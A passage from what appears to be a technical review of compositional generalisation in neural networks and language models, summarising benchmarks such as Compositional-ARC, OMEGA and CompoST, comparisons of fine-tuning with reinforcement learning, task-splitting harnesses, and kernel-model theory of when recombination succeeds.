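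Changing the rules revealed a sharper limit, on the number of circles the network could learn to produce. Every function in training produced between two and eight circles. The network could learn to repeat a colour any number of times in that range, though less reliably towards the top, but it couldn't learn to produce just one circle or nine. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any functions that produced four circles, it could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, even though its training included functions that produced three and five.

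Woydt and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in the validation episodes. In the worst episode, the network got only 41% of answers right and often treated a word for "twice" as "thrice". It may have learned some of these mistakes in training, since the researchers seem to have tested the version trained on human-like errors, but that version should still be right about 80% of the time.

Lake and Baroni had already accepted part of this criticism. They wrote that a test query can be out-of-distribution relative to its study examples, but that the episode as a whole must resemble the training episodes. Meta-learning alone won't enable a standard network to generalise beyond such episodes. They also reported that their best network could infer some rules that had not occurred in training, but the failures at one and nine repetitions considerably limit that finding.

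Irie and Lake (2024) later defended training the skill directly. In *Overcoming classic challenges for artificial neural networks by providing incentives and practice*, they argue that researchers have underestimated networks by testing them on abilities that training never rewarded. They compare this with forgetting in networks that train on one task after another. Such a network is scored only on the current task, so training does not reward it for remembering earlier ones. Ordinary training likewise does not reward learning rules that extend to new combinations. On this view, networks had lacked practice at recombining, and providing it is as legitimate as teaching a child.

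This reasonably answers the complaint that the network had practice. It accounts less well for the failures on nearby rules, because practice at learning rules should produce a skill that extends at least slightly beyond the rules practised. For example, a person who has learned "three times" and "five times" does not need separate lessons for "four times".

### From words to grids

*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to pictures. Its puzzles follow the style of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a well-known set of puzzles in which the solver infers how coloured grids change. The solver has to work out the steps from examples, whereas the networks in COGITAO receive a list of steps to carry out.

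Each puzzle has a 10×10 grid and three hidden rules, one triggered by an object's shape, one by its colour and one by the presence of a particular second object. In one puzzle, L-shaped objects move down one cell, green objects flip over, and objects that share the grid with a grey diagonal grow upwards by one row. The solver sees 12 examples, two for each rule alone and two for each pair of rules. The query shows a green L beside the grey diagonal, so all three changes apply together.

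The design withholds combinations at two levels. The examples in a puzzle never show all three rules at once, and some sets of three changes never occur in any training puzzle. The five kinds of change (moving, rotating, reflecting, growing and recolouring) make ten possible sets of three, and Mondorf and colleagues reserved 20% of these for validation and testing. A network might train on puzzles that combine moving, rotating and reflecting, while puzzles that combine moving, rotating and growing appear only in the test.

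They trained a transformer with 5.7 million weights on 82,908 episodes and compared it with five pretrained language models. Three were general-purpose. The other two came from the winning entry in a 2024 ARC competition and had already trained on puzzles of this style. The "direct" column is for an easier task, in which three examples show the full combination. An answer counts as correct only if every cell is right.

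| Model | Direct (%) | Withheld combination (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 22.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1 | 2.7 |
| o3-mini, January 2025 version, low effort | 64.0 | 0.5 |
| ARC model, 3 billion weights | 85.9 | 0.9 |
| The same, after training on the test puzzles' examples | – | 73.7 |
| ARC model, 8 billion weights | 95.7 | 0.7 |
| The same, after training on the test puzzles' examples | – | 78.2 |
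| Small transformer with meta-learning | 99.9 | 78.3 |

The small transformer averaged 86.7% over four choices of withheld sets, with a standard deviation of 6 points. It scored 88.1% on a version with more directions and colours.

The three general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, so their scores are poor evidence about current models. The comparison was also uneven, because those models had only a prompt, whereas the small transformer had trained on tens of thousands of similar puzzles. The ARC models are more informative, and show that relevant training made far more difference than size. Both scored below 1% until they trained on the study examples of the test puzzles, which show single rules and pairs but never all three together. After that training, the larger one matched a network about 1,400 times smaller.

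Mondorf and colleagues also removed parts of the small transformer's training. Without examples of single rules, average accuracy fell from 86.7% to 75.3%. Without examples of pairs, it fell to 21.0% and varied widely between splits. The network was therefore much better at extending a combination by one rule than at joining three rules it had seen only separately. Removing the practice at copying study answers also lowered accuracy by 18 points.

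### Similar answers from different processes

Even a close match between a network and people leaves open how each of them reaches the answer. Lake and Baroni's own comparison illustrates this. They measured how well several models predicted the participants' responses in the invented language, using log-likelihood, where a value closer to zero means a better prediction:

| Model | Log-likelihood |
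|---|---|
| Explicit rules plus human-like errors | −357.2 |
| Meta-learning with human-like errors | −358.1 |
| Meta-learning on correct answers only | −496.9 |
| Explicit rules plus random slips | −538.8 |
| Ordinary transformer | −1,264.7 |

The first two rows are practically tied, so these data can't show whether people behave more like a model that applies written symbolic rules or a neural network without any. Adding human-like errors improved both kinds of model by far more than the difference between them. The network had a clear advantage on the guessing task without examples, where it had trained on other participants' responses and could pick up habits that the symbolic model could not represent.

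Vegner and colleagues cite a precedent from animal research. Psychologists used match-to-sample, which is also in the Abstract Reasoning Tasks suite, to test whether animals understand "same" and "different". Later experiments showed that some animals had solved the task by responding to how varied the items in a set were, without comparing the items. Vegner and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to examine a network's internal representations.

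The network's success shows that a standard transformer can learn to combine new words from a handful of examples, without built-in symbols. It is weaker evidence about how people learn to do this. Lake and Baroni say that training on 100,000 artificial languages is not a plausible account of childhood, though they think children may get better at learning and combining words through less specialised practice. The people in their study had no comparable training on the task, only their ordinary experience of language.

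A better comparison between the network and people would give people the instructions on which the network fails. Goodale and Mascarenhas acknowledge that the 2023 participants never saw these instructions and that people might make the same mistakes, although they strongly doubt it. If people could easily repeat a colour nine times after seeing a few examples, the network would resemble them only on instructions like those in its training. But if people, like the network, did worse when the held-out colour was yellow, the network would be a better model of people than its critics think.

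## Pretrained language models on new combinations

When a network is trained from scratch on an invented language, the designers choose all of its training data. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a large share of the public internet, which may include the combinations that a benchmark withholds. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, call this problem "combination leakage". Many developers keep their training data private, so outsiders cannot check for it. Schmidt, Schubert and Cimiano (2025), in *CompoST*, point out that even public training data are too large to search for much beyond exact matches. Replacing words with invented ones, as in the audits described earlier, removes only part of the leakage.

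Researchers can still withhold a combination from any training they add. They take a pretrained model, train it further on the separate parts, and test it on the combination before and after. If the model improves a lot on the parts but not on the combination, the extra training did not teach it to combine them, whatever its pretraining data contained. An improvement on the combination is harder to interpret, because the extra training may only have brought out something the model learned in pretraining.

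The alternative is to prompt the model without further training. This shows whether a particular model can solve a particular problem, but it can't show that the combination was new to the model. A failure may also come from an unfamiliar format or vocabulary.

Scores from both designs go out of date quickly. Most of the models below date from 2024 and 2025. Most of those that researchers trained further have 4 to 30 billion weights, probably far fewer than the leading models of late 2026 have.

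### OMEGA: three ways to differ from the training problems

In June 2025, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, applied generalisation regimes to mathematics. They wrote 40 problem templates, and a program fills in each template and computes the answer. The templates have graded levels of complexity. OMEGA has three kinds of split:

- Exploratory: the test has larger problems of the same kind. Training asks how many rectangles can be formed from the sides and diagonals of a regular octagon, and the test asks the same about a twelve-sided polygon.
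- Compositional: training covers two skills separately, and the test needs both. One training problem asks for the greatest common divisor of 21,385 and 2,961, which is 329. Another asks for the roots of −36x³ + 272x² − 412x − 240, which are 5, 3 and −4/9. The test asks for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4. They factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1.
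- Transformative: the test problem looks familiar but needs a different method. Training asks how many five-letter words can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. Going through the cases gives 130. The test asks for the number of words of length n, given three letters and n − 1 copies of each. There are too many cases to list for a general n, but it is easy to count all 3ⁿ words and subtract the three that would need n copies of one letter.

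The exploratory split tests productivity. The transformative split has no counterpart in the earlier benchmarks, because it withholds the method rather than a combination of known methods.

Sun and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024, on about 1,000 problems for each kind of split. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries to solve a problem, a program checks the answer, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

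On the exploratory split, the model was trained on levels 1 and 2 and tested on level 3. In logic puzzles, where it started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 points on the training levels and by 53 points on level 3. In geometry, the gains were 31 and 8 points. Gains soon disappeared at higher levels. On greatest common divisors, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3% even after training on levels 1 to 4.

On the compositional split, training often raised accuracy on single skills to above 69%. Accuracy at counting the shapes formed by rotating a polygon's diagonals, for example, rose from 13% to over 80%. Accuracy on problems that needed two skills together typically rose by only about 6 points. The two best pairs gained 7.5 and 15 points, while the combination of common divisors and polynomial roots did not improve at all. When the researchers replaced one skill in a pair with a similar one, most of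 the gain disappeared.

These results have two weaknesses as evidence about recombination. First, the model had not learned every skill well. Its accuracy on one pattern-matching skill rose only from 6% to 22%, and a model that lacks a skill will also fail on combinations that require it. Second, the test problems require more than the two skills. Sun and colleagues deliberately avoided problems that can be solved by applying one skill and then the other. Unlike "jump twice" in SCAN, finding the common divisor of two polynomials requires an extra idea, that polynomials share factors much as whole numbers do, and neither training problem shows this.

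On the transformative split, accuracy after training was often 0%. One setting gained 10 points, but only because the old method still worked on some of the simpler test problems. In another, on matrix rank, the model solved 70% of the test problems before training. Training raised its accuracy on familiar problems by 56 points but lowered it on the test problems by 30 points, so training seems to have strengthened the familiar method and weakened others.

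The team also prompted four leading models of early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. All four did well on the simplest problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero on the most complex. On matrix rank, DeepSeek-R1 spent about 65% of its reasoning on calculation at the lowest level of complexity and under 40% at the highest, where it guessed more instead. Its calculations were more accurate at the higher levels, so arithmetic errors do not explain the decline. Much stronger models have since replaced all four.

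### Rewarding the whole answer

Two common ways to train a pretrained model further are supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce correct answers one token at a time. A wrong answer can match the correct one in most positions, so fine-tuning may only weakly penalise errors in the overall structure. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (Fu and Liu, May 2026) compared the two methods on SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and CFQ.

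They used a reinforcement-learning method called GRPO, as Sun and colleagues had. For each training question, the model writes eight answers. An answer earns a reward of 1 if it is exactly right and 0 otherwise, and each answer then receives an "advantage":

`advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group`

If two of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. Training therefore makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

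Reinforcement learning alone was unstable, so Fu and Liu began with some supervised fine-tuning. They therefore compare supervised fine-tuning alone with supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the withheld combinations, averaged over three runs. Both models date from 2024.

| Model and training | SCAN, longer | SCAN, "turn left" | COGS | GeoQuery, new templates | GeoQuery, longer | CFQ, maximum divergence |
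|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, supervised | 11.9 | 69.0 | 81.1 | 50.4 | 43.2 | 81.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement | 18.5 | 71.5 | 83.9 | 52.5 | 45.9 | 83.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, supervised | 18.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 | 73.7 | 28.2 | 78.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, reinforcement | 22.7 | 79.1 | 83.2 | 75.3 | 32.1 | 80.5 |

Reinforcement learning did better in all twelve comparisons, by 1 to 7 points. Fu and Liu do not report how much the runs varied, so any of the smaller differences could be due to chance, but one method is unlikely to do better all twelve times by chance. A second reward, which gave partial credit for the right parts and structure, helped Llama on SCAN's longer commands (23.4%) but otherwise made little difference.

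The two methods produced different mistakes. In wrong answers on CFQ and GeoQuery, the supervised models used more of the three-token fragments that were common in training. This suggests that they fell back on familiar pieces of output.

Reinforcement learning did not greatly widen the range of problems the models could solve, however. Fu and Liu drew ten answers per question from Llama and counted a question as solved if any of them was right:

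| Test | Training | One attempt (%) | Ten attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN, longer | supervised | 11.0 | 23.8 |
| SCAN, longer | reinforcement | 18.6 | 23.8 |
| CFQ, third maximum-divergence split | supervised | 77.9 | 83.3 |
| CFQ, third maximum-divergence split | reinforcement | 81.6 | 83.4 |

The difference between the methods disappears when each model gets ten attempts. The supervised model could already produce most of the right answers, and reinforcement learning mainly made it more likely to give them on the first attempt.

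By Csordás and colleagues' analysis, a model that handled the extra length in SCAN but none of the combinations missing from training would score 20%. The limit of about 24% is close to that, so reinforcement learning may have fixed most of the problem with length but almost none of the one with new combinations.

On CFQ, both pretrained models score about 80%, while Csordás and colleagues' transformers, trained from scratch, averaged 20%. Part of this improvement may come from CFQ being in the pretraining data, because it has been public since 2019. Pretraining did not help everywhere, as both models still score below the 90.3% that Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network reached on "turn left" in 2017.

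### Practising parts or practising combinations

OMEGA's compositional split trains a model on separate skills and tests whether it can combine them. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (September 2026), He, Li and colleagues compared this approach directly with training on the combinations. Their tasks use data structures such as arrays and search trees. A single-step problem might give the list [1, 2, 3] and ask the model to insert 4 at position 2, counting from zero, which produces [1, 2, 4, 3]. A combined problem would continue by deleting the item at position 0, which leaves [2, 4, 3], and then inserting 5 at position 1, which gives the answer [2, 5, 4, 3].

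He and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a model from 2025, on single steps and another on combined problems, with the same number of training steps. Training used lengths of 5 to 10, and the test went up to 30. There were three levels of combination:

1. The same operation repeated, such as a series of insertions.
2. Insertions and deletions mixed.
3. Branches that later merge. In the test task, the model builds a tree in which a result can depend on two earlier results, so it has to go back and find them both.

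Training on single steps improved accuracy on those steps but carried over poorly to combined problems. Training on combined problems improved accuracy on them and left single-step accuracy about as high as single-step training did. The difference was largest at the third level, where both copies of the model were nearly perfect on single steps. On longer combined problems, the accuracy of the copy trained on single steps fell almost to zero. The copy trained on combined problems did much better, though its accuracy also fell rapidly as the problems got longer. He and colleagues saw the same pattern at the second level with Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, and in a small trial where models had to call one or several software tools.

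Accumulated error explains part of this. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time, independently, will complete 30 steps correctly only 55% of the time. But combined problems also include situations that single-step training rarely or never covers, such as switching from insertion to deletion partway through. He and colleagues prove a bound that depends on both factors. In their experiments, the copy trained on single steps stayed close to the untrained model no matter how many switches a problem contained.

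The comparison slightly favours the second copy, because a combined problem includes several operations, which gives more practice per training step. This advantage probably matters little for the basic operations, since both copies did about equally well on those. Combined training brought only modest gains on tasks that needed a new skill, such as working in several dimensions.

These findings help explain OMEGA's results, because Sun and colleagues trained only on the parts, and such training transfers poorly to combinations. Compositional-ARC had shown something similar in a small transformer, which did far worse without practice on pairs of rules.

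Xu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Composition-RL*, used combined problems to improve models on ordinary ones. They joined existing mathematics problems so that the answer to the first supplies a number in the second, which means the model has to solve the first before it can start on the second. In one example, the first problem is to find the sum of the values of n for which |2n − 7| = 3. The sum is 7, which they called X. They then replaced the number 1 in the second problem with Y and added that "Y is 6 less than X".

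Training on 12,000 combined problems instead of 12,000 ordinary ones raised the average score on four sets of competition problems from 16.6% to 18.8% for a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and from 25.7% to 30.4% for a 14-billion-parameter one. The score of a 30-billion-parameter version rose from 15.5% to 30.1%, but this probably exaggerates the benefit, because after ordinary training it scored lower than the smallest model.

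The gains may not have come from learning to combine. Within 50 training steps, all of the 4-billion-weight model's attempts were correct on more than half of the ordinary problems. GRPO learns nothing from problems the model always solves, so making them harder without combining them might also have helped. The test problems were also ordinary ones, so the scores do not directly measure performance on new combinations.

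### Splitting a long task into familiar calls

In all these experiments, the network has to handle the new or longer problem itself. Another approach is to break the problem up so that the network receives only familiar pieces.

In 2022 and 2023, researchers first used prompting methods to improve pretrained language models' results on SCAN and CFQ. In one such method, least-to-most prompting, a model breaks a long input into shorter ones and solves them in turn. This work is now mainly of historical interest. SCAN's commands and answers had been public since 2017, so a high score could not show that a model could handle combinations it had not seen, and specially designed networks had already scored 100% on SCAN by 2020.

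In November 2026, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied what happens when a model is trained to split tasks. A harness is the program around a language model. It decides what text the model sees, runs any code the model writes and returns the results. Their main harness, the Recursive Language Model, works as follows:

1. The harness stores the long document in a Python session. At first, the main model sees only the question and the document's size.
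2. The model writes code to look at a few lines and cut the document into pieces.
3. The code sends each piece, with a short question, to a fresh call of the same model.
4. The code combines the replies, and the main model checks the result and submits an answer.

Suppose the task is to count how many entries in a long list are questions about a place. Each model call labels one batch of entries, and the code adds up the labels. A list eight times as long needs eight times as many calls, but the prompts don't get longer. Zhang and colleagues call such a task "locally in-distribution" because every call is familiar even though the whole task is not.

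They trained Qwen3-30B, a model from July 2025, on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. In the most extreme case, the training documents were 32,000 to 64,000 tokens long and the test documents were 2 to 4 million. With the harness, the model's scores on the long versions rose during training along with its scores on the short ones. Without it, the model often learned the short tasks faster, but its improvement did not carry over to the long ones. These results come from a single seed.

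The trained harness also transferred to different material. It did better at labelling spam after training to label questions by type, and better at finding similar mathematics problems after training to find writing in a similar style.

#### Does the network generalise, or the program?

A second harness, which let the model write code but not call fresh copies of itself, separates the contribution of code from that of the extra calls. It still did well on tasks that code alone can solve, such as following links through a graph. A program for this works on a graph of any size, so the program explains the success on longer versions. On tasks that require judging each entry's meaning, code was not enough, and the harness with extra calls did better. The network is essential to those tasks, but it always works on pieces of a familiar size.

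Zhang and colleagues also tested two models on eight harder benchmarks with long documents. The table shows average scores out of 100:

| Set-up | Qwen3-30B (2025) | Qwen3.8-27B (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| No harness | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Harness, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Harness, reinforcement learning on the short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Harness, reinforcement learning on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
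| Harness, supervised training on synthetic tasks | – | 58.5 |

The older model did worse with the harness than without it, so the harness helps only if the network uses it well. For the newer model, the harness alone added 15.6 points, and the best training added another 12.4. Training on the short tasks added only 2.4 points, because the harder benchmarks require splitting the work differently.

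The best result, 58.5, depended on help from Claude Opus 5.5. For each benchmark, it examined separate examples, worked out a program that could solve them, and built practice tasks with different content but the same kind of solution. The result therefore shows that a model can apply a practised way of splitting a task to new content, but it is not evidence that the model can find the right split for an unfamiliar kind of task.

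In a final experiment, the model had to solve four tasks in a row, each of which unlocked the next. Zhang and colleagues chose the tasks from 87 that the trained 27-billion-weight model solved 97.5% of the time when given separately. If success on each task were independent, the model would complete about 90% of the chains, but it completed 55.2%. Adding a hint to pass the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of the model lowered this to 47.2%, while training the model to do so raised it to 77.5%. Even with the harness available, the model did not reliably combine tasks it could already solve until it was trained on that kind of combination.

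The program is thus mainly responsible for success on longer inputs, since the network never has to process the full length. The network produces the plan and solves the pieces. Much the same was true of LANE, which solved SCAN by replacing phrases with variables. This division of credit matters for Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument that the symbols explain what such a system can do, since here the symbols are written out in Python, though it may not matter to anyone who just needs a working system.

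For reference, Zhang and colleagues also plot the scores of GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 OpenAI model, in the same harness. They did not train it on the short tasks, so its scores show what a recent frontier model can do, but not whether it generalises from short tasks to long ones.

### Prompting with all the parts in view

CompoST, published in July 2025, compares prompting with fine-tuning on the same questions. As in CFQ, the model translates questions into SPARQL, but here the queries are for DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia. One question asks who is both married to Marian Shields Robinson's child and a parent of Malia Obama. Two simpler questions contain everything needed to answer it, one asking for the spouse of Robinson's child and the other for a person who is both Michelle Obama's spouse and Malia Obama's parent.

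Schmidt and colleagues started from sets of up to nine linked facts and wrote a question for every connected part of each set. Training questions use up to 75% of a set's facts in the easy version, 50% in the medium version and 25% in the hard one, though training always includes some questions with two facts. The test questions use the most facts.

The researchers ran each model's query on the database and compared the results with the correct ones. The F1 score combines the share of returned results that are right with the share of right results that the query returned, and 1 is a perfect score. The table shows the best test scores, all from models released in 2024:

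| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting with chosen examples | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| All the necessary parts in the prompt | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

The first row is weak evidence about recombination. On the hard version, the prompted model scored only about 0.51 even on questions about a single fact, so it often failed when there was nothing to combine. DBpedia has its own names for relations, and a model that hasn't learned them can't write a correct query.

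Fine-tuning taught GPT-4o-mini the names, and it scored at least 0.92 on the training questions, so its low test scores are better evidence of a problem with new combinations. On the hard version, it handled questions with three facts side by side after training on at most two, but scored 0.01 on questions with all nine facts. Schmidt and colleagues present CompoST as a test of systematicity. It also tests productivity, because the test questions join more facts than the training questions built from the same set, and the scores do not separate the two.

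For the last row, the researchers put up to ten simpler questions and their queries into the prompt. Together these covered every fact in the test question, so the model did not need to remember any names. Scores then depended much less on the version, but even the best was 0.57. The models of 2024 therefore had real difficulty combining these queries, though later models may not have this difficulty.

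### Asking the model to state the rules

In April 2026, Xu and colleagues proposed measuring compositionality without a split, so there are no withheld combinations to leak. They show a model all the data and ask it for a program that reproduces them.

In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4×4 grid of dots and stars. Each position in the string has two possible letters and controls four cells of the grid. The model receives all 16 possible strings with their grids. If it detects the structure, it can write eight short rules, one for each letter. Otherwise, it can still list the 16 grids.

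The score depends on the size of the program's table of rules, where each letter or cell in a rule counts as 1. Eight rules that link one letter to four cells have a total size of 8 × (1 + 4) = 40. A full list of 16 grids has a size of 16 × (4 + 16) = 320. Each grid that the program gets wrong adds 20, the size of a separate entry for it. The score is then

`score = 100 × (320 − total size) / 280`

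with any value outside the range from 0 to 100 moved to the nearer end. The eight correct rules score 100 and the full list scores 0. A program with eight compact rules and two wrong grids has a total size of 80 and scores about 86.

Xu and colleagues varied which cells each letter controls: a row, a 2×2 block, a column or four random cells. They tested 11 models from 2024 and early 2025, including these five:

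| Model | Rows | Blocks | Columns | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 84.7 | 47.6 | 14.7 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The rules are equally simple in all four versions, and only the position of the cells changes. Xu and colleagues suggest that rows are easiest because a model reads the grid as text, where the cells of a row are next to each other and those of a column are not. When they shuffled which letter controlled which row, most of the models' scores fell, so the models had also relied on the first letter going with the first row. Poor programming is an unlikely cause, because the four models they checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time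 when given the random rules in words.

A low score does not always mean that a model missed the structure. Listing all 16 grids reproduces the data perfectly, and o3-mini did almost exactly that on random cells, with a total size of about 320 and hardly any errors. It may have failed to find the rules, or it may not have searched for them because a list was enough to reproduce the data.

Xu and colleagues also ran an ordinary test for comparison, showing four models eight of the strings with their grids and asking for the grid of a new string. The reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, from late 2025, got 100% of cases right for rows, 87% for blocks, 53% for columns and 30% for random cells. Its scores for stating the rules, in the same order, were 64.5, 1.9, 0 and 0. Across the four models, the two measures were not significantly correlated. A model can often get a new combination right without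 writing down a compact rule for it, so a rule-writing test cannot simply replace a test on withheld combinations.

Leakage was also less of a problem in the ordinary test than assumed in the proposal. The researchers created the mapping between letters and cells for the experiment, so it is unlikely to have appeared in a model's pretraining data. Lake and Baroni's invented language had the same advantage. A benchmark can therefore continue to withhold combinations and still limit leakage if a program generates new rules for every test.

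## Theory of when recombination succeeds

The experiments so far mostly show after the fact which held-out combinations a network can handle. A theory should predict this from the training data and the network's design. No theory yet does this for neural networks in general, but several results do for simplified networks or tasks, and some of their predictions also hold for larger networks.

### Adding up values for familiar parts

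*When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2025) analyses kernel models, which turn each input into a fixed set of features and learn only how much weight to give each one. Very wide neural networks behave much like kernel models when their internal features hardly change during training.

The main theorem assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many attributes they share, so a small dark circle is as similar to a small dark square as to a small light circle. It also assumes that training starts with every weight at zero and uses gradient descent, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error. Under these assumptions, the model's output for a new input is a sum of numbers, one for each attribute value or combination of attribute values in that input that also occurred in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld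 call this conjunction-wise additivity.

Suppose images vary only in size and shade, and training covers three of the four combinations:

| | Light | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 1 |
| Large | 1 | ? |

At least two rules fit these cells. One counts how many of the properties "large" and "dark" an image has, so the missing answer is 2. Another is XOR, which gives 1 if the image has exactly one of these properties and 0 otherwise, so the missing answer is 0.

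Take a model with one feature for each size and one for each shade. Its output for a large dark image is the weight of "large" plus the weight of "dark", and the training cells determine this sum:

`large + dark = (large + light) + (small + dark) − (small + light) = 1 + 1 − 0 = 2`

The model recovers the count but gets XOR wrong. The training data are the same for both rules, so the difference must come from the model's design.

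Adding a feature for each pair of size and shade would let the model fit any training table, including a complete XOR table, but it would still get XOR wrong in the missing cell. No training image activates the feature for "large and dark", so its weight stays at zero and the output is still the sum of the weights for "large" and "dark".

With three attributes, a model can also use what it learned about pairs of attributes. If training includes large dark squares but no large dark stars, the output for a large dark star can include a value for "large and dark". However, a kernel model that learns that A matches B and B matches C still can't infer that A matches C, because matching can't be expressed as a sum of one value per item. It can infer A > C from A > B and B > C, because it only needs to give each item a suitable value.

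### Memorisation leak and shortcut bias

A kernel model can also fail on a rule it can represent. With the pair features included, many sets of weights fit the three training cells above. Gradient descent finds the set with the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the values over many features. If all features are equally strong, "large" and "dark" each get a weight of 3/7, and so do the pairs "large and light" and "small and dark". The prediction for a large dark image is therefore 6/7, or about 0.86, instead of the correct count of 2. The model has stored part of the value of "large" and "dark" in the weights for particular pairs, which don't affect its prediction for a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak.

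They calculate its size for a task in which the model adds two hidden numbers. Suppose *p* of the numbers occur with every partner in training, all other pairs are held out, and both the full set of numbers and these *p* numbers average zero. The model then predicts the true sum multiplied by

`m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S)`

where S is the share of the representation that encodes each single number. Without pair features, S is 0.5 and m is 1. If S is 0.4 and p is 1, m is 0.67, so the model's answer to 2 + 3 is about 3.3. With p at 4, m rises to 0.89. Whether the test requires interpolation or extrapolation makes no difference to the formula.

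The other failure, shortcut bias, appears in a task with a context and two features. The first feature determines the category in context 1, and the second determines it in context 2. Each feature has six values, three for each category. The hardest split withholds all nine combinations in which the first feature indicates category 2 and the second indicates category 1. Of the 27 combinations left for training, 18 belong to category 1 in context 1, and 18 belong to category 2 in context 2. A model can therefore get two-thirds of the training data right from the context alone and memorise the rest, but this shortcut gives the wrong answer on every test item. Lippl and Stachenfeld's kernel models scored either 100% or 0%, depending on how strongly they encoded pairs.

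They then trained deep networks on images of two handwritten digits or two photographed objects. On the addition task, predictions for new pairs were too close to zero, as the formula implies. Placing the digits closer together made a convolutional network encode pairs more strongly and moved its predictions even closer to zero. Training on more combinations generally reduced this error. On the context task, the networks did worse than chance on the hardest split and better than chance on two easier ones.

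These checks support the theory's account of the two failure modes, but a kernel model can in principle solve both tasks, so the checks don't show that deep networks must fail on XOR. A deep network can learn new features during training, which the theory excludes, and Lippl and Stachenfeld accept that other ways of learning could overcome the limits they found.

### How many examples each part needs

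A network can combine parts only if it has learned them well enough. Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (*Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, 2022) measured how many examples this takes, using randomly generated finite-state transducers. A transducer reads a string one symbol at a time, and for each symbol it writes an output symbol and moves to its next state. It might write "x" for an "a" read in state 1, but "y" for an "a" read in state 2. Each step is called a transition, and every string combines several of them.

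The team generated 2,800 transducers with 10 to 100 states. For each one, they usually collected 20,000 pairs of input and output strings and trained a recurrent network on 80% of them. The networks nearly always learned a transducer completely or failed. Success required about 400 training examples for each transition. In the few cases of partial learning, the network had enough examples of the transitions near the start. A larger network succeeded with fewer examples, so the threshold of 400 applies only to this set-up.

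The test strings came from a random split, so the experiment shows how much training a network needs on each part before it can use that part in new strings, but not what happens when designers withhold a particular combination.

SCAN, the task of turning commands into actions, does not fit this pattern. A transducer for SCAN needs 7,728 states, so if every transition needed 400 examples, SCAN's roughly 20,000 would be far too few. Yet Valvoda and colleagues' network learned the random split almost perfectly. They point out that a very small grammar generates SCAN, so counting transitions exaggerates its complexity. In SCAN, "twice" works the same way for every verb, whereas in a random transducer the network cannot use one transition to predict the others.

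### When covering every part is not enough

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines what a learner can infer by substitution alone. In its simplest task, two symbols determine a hidden value, which combines with a third symbol to determine the answer. Random tables define both steps, so the learner can't exploit arithmetic regularities.

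Suppose the pairs (3, 7) and (12, 5) lead to the same answer when the third symbol is 9. This is evidence that the pairs are interchangeable. A learner that has also seen the answer to (3, 7, 20) can then infer the answer to (12, 5, 20). The coverage of a training set is every input a learner can reach from a training example through such swaps. A learner that relies on substitution alone has no basis for answering inputs outside the coverage.

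With 50 symbols, 5,000 training examples were enough to cover every test item built from familiar steps if one shared context counts as sufficient evidence, but a transformer needed more. After training on 10,000 examples, it was most accurate on items with many shared contexts, and it was still less accurate on items with few after 50,000 passes through the data. Accuracy stayed at chance on test items that were not covered.

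The structure of the task can make this worse. If the second symbol affects the answer directly as well as through the hidden value, two pairs with the same hidden value may no longer be interchangeable. Chang and colleagues found that networks then formed separate versions of the hidden value for different contexts, which impaired generalisation. Networks trained to write out intermediate steps needed less data, but their training data still had to include nearly all combinations of the familiar steps.

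In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, small transformers learned sequences of functions, such as sorting a string and then shifting each letter. When models trained only on final answers, their accuracy on new sequences fell to nearly zero if no training sequence produced the same overall behaviour as a test sequence, even though each function was familiar. Accuracy also fell as the functions' positions and neighbours in the test differed more from those in training, even for models trained on the intermediate results.

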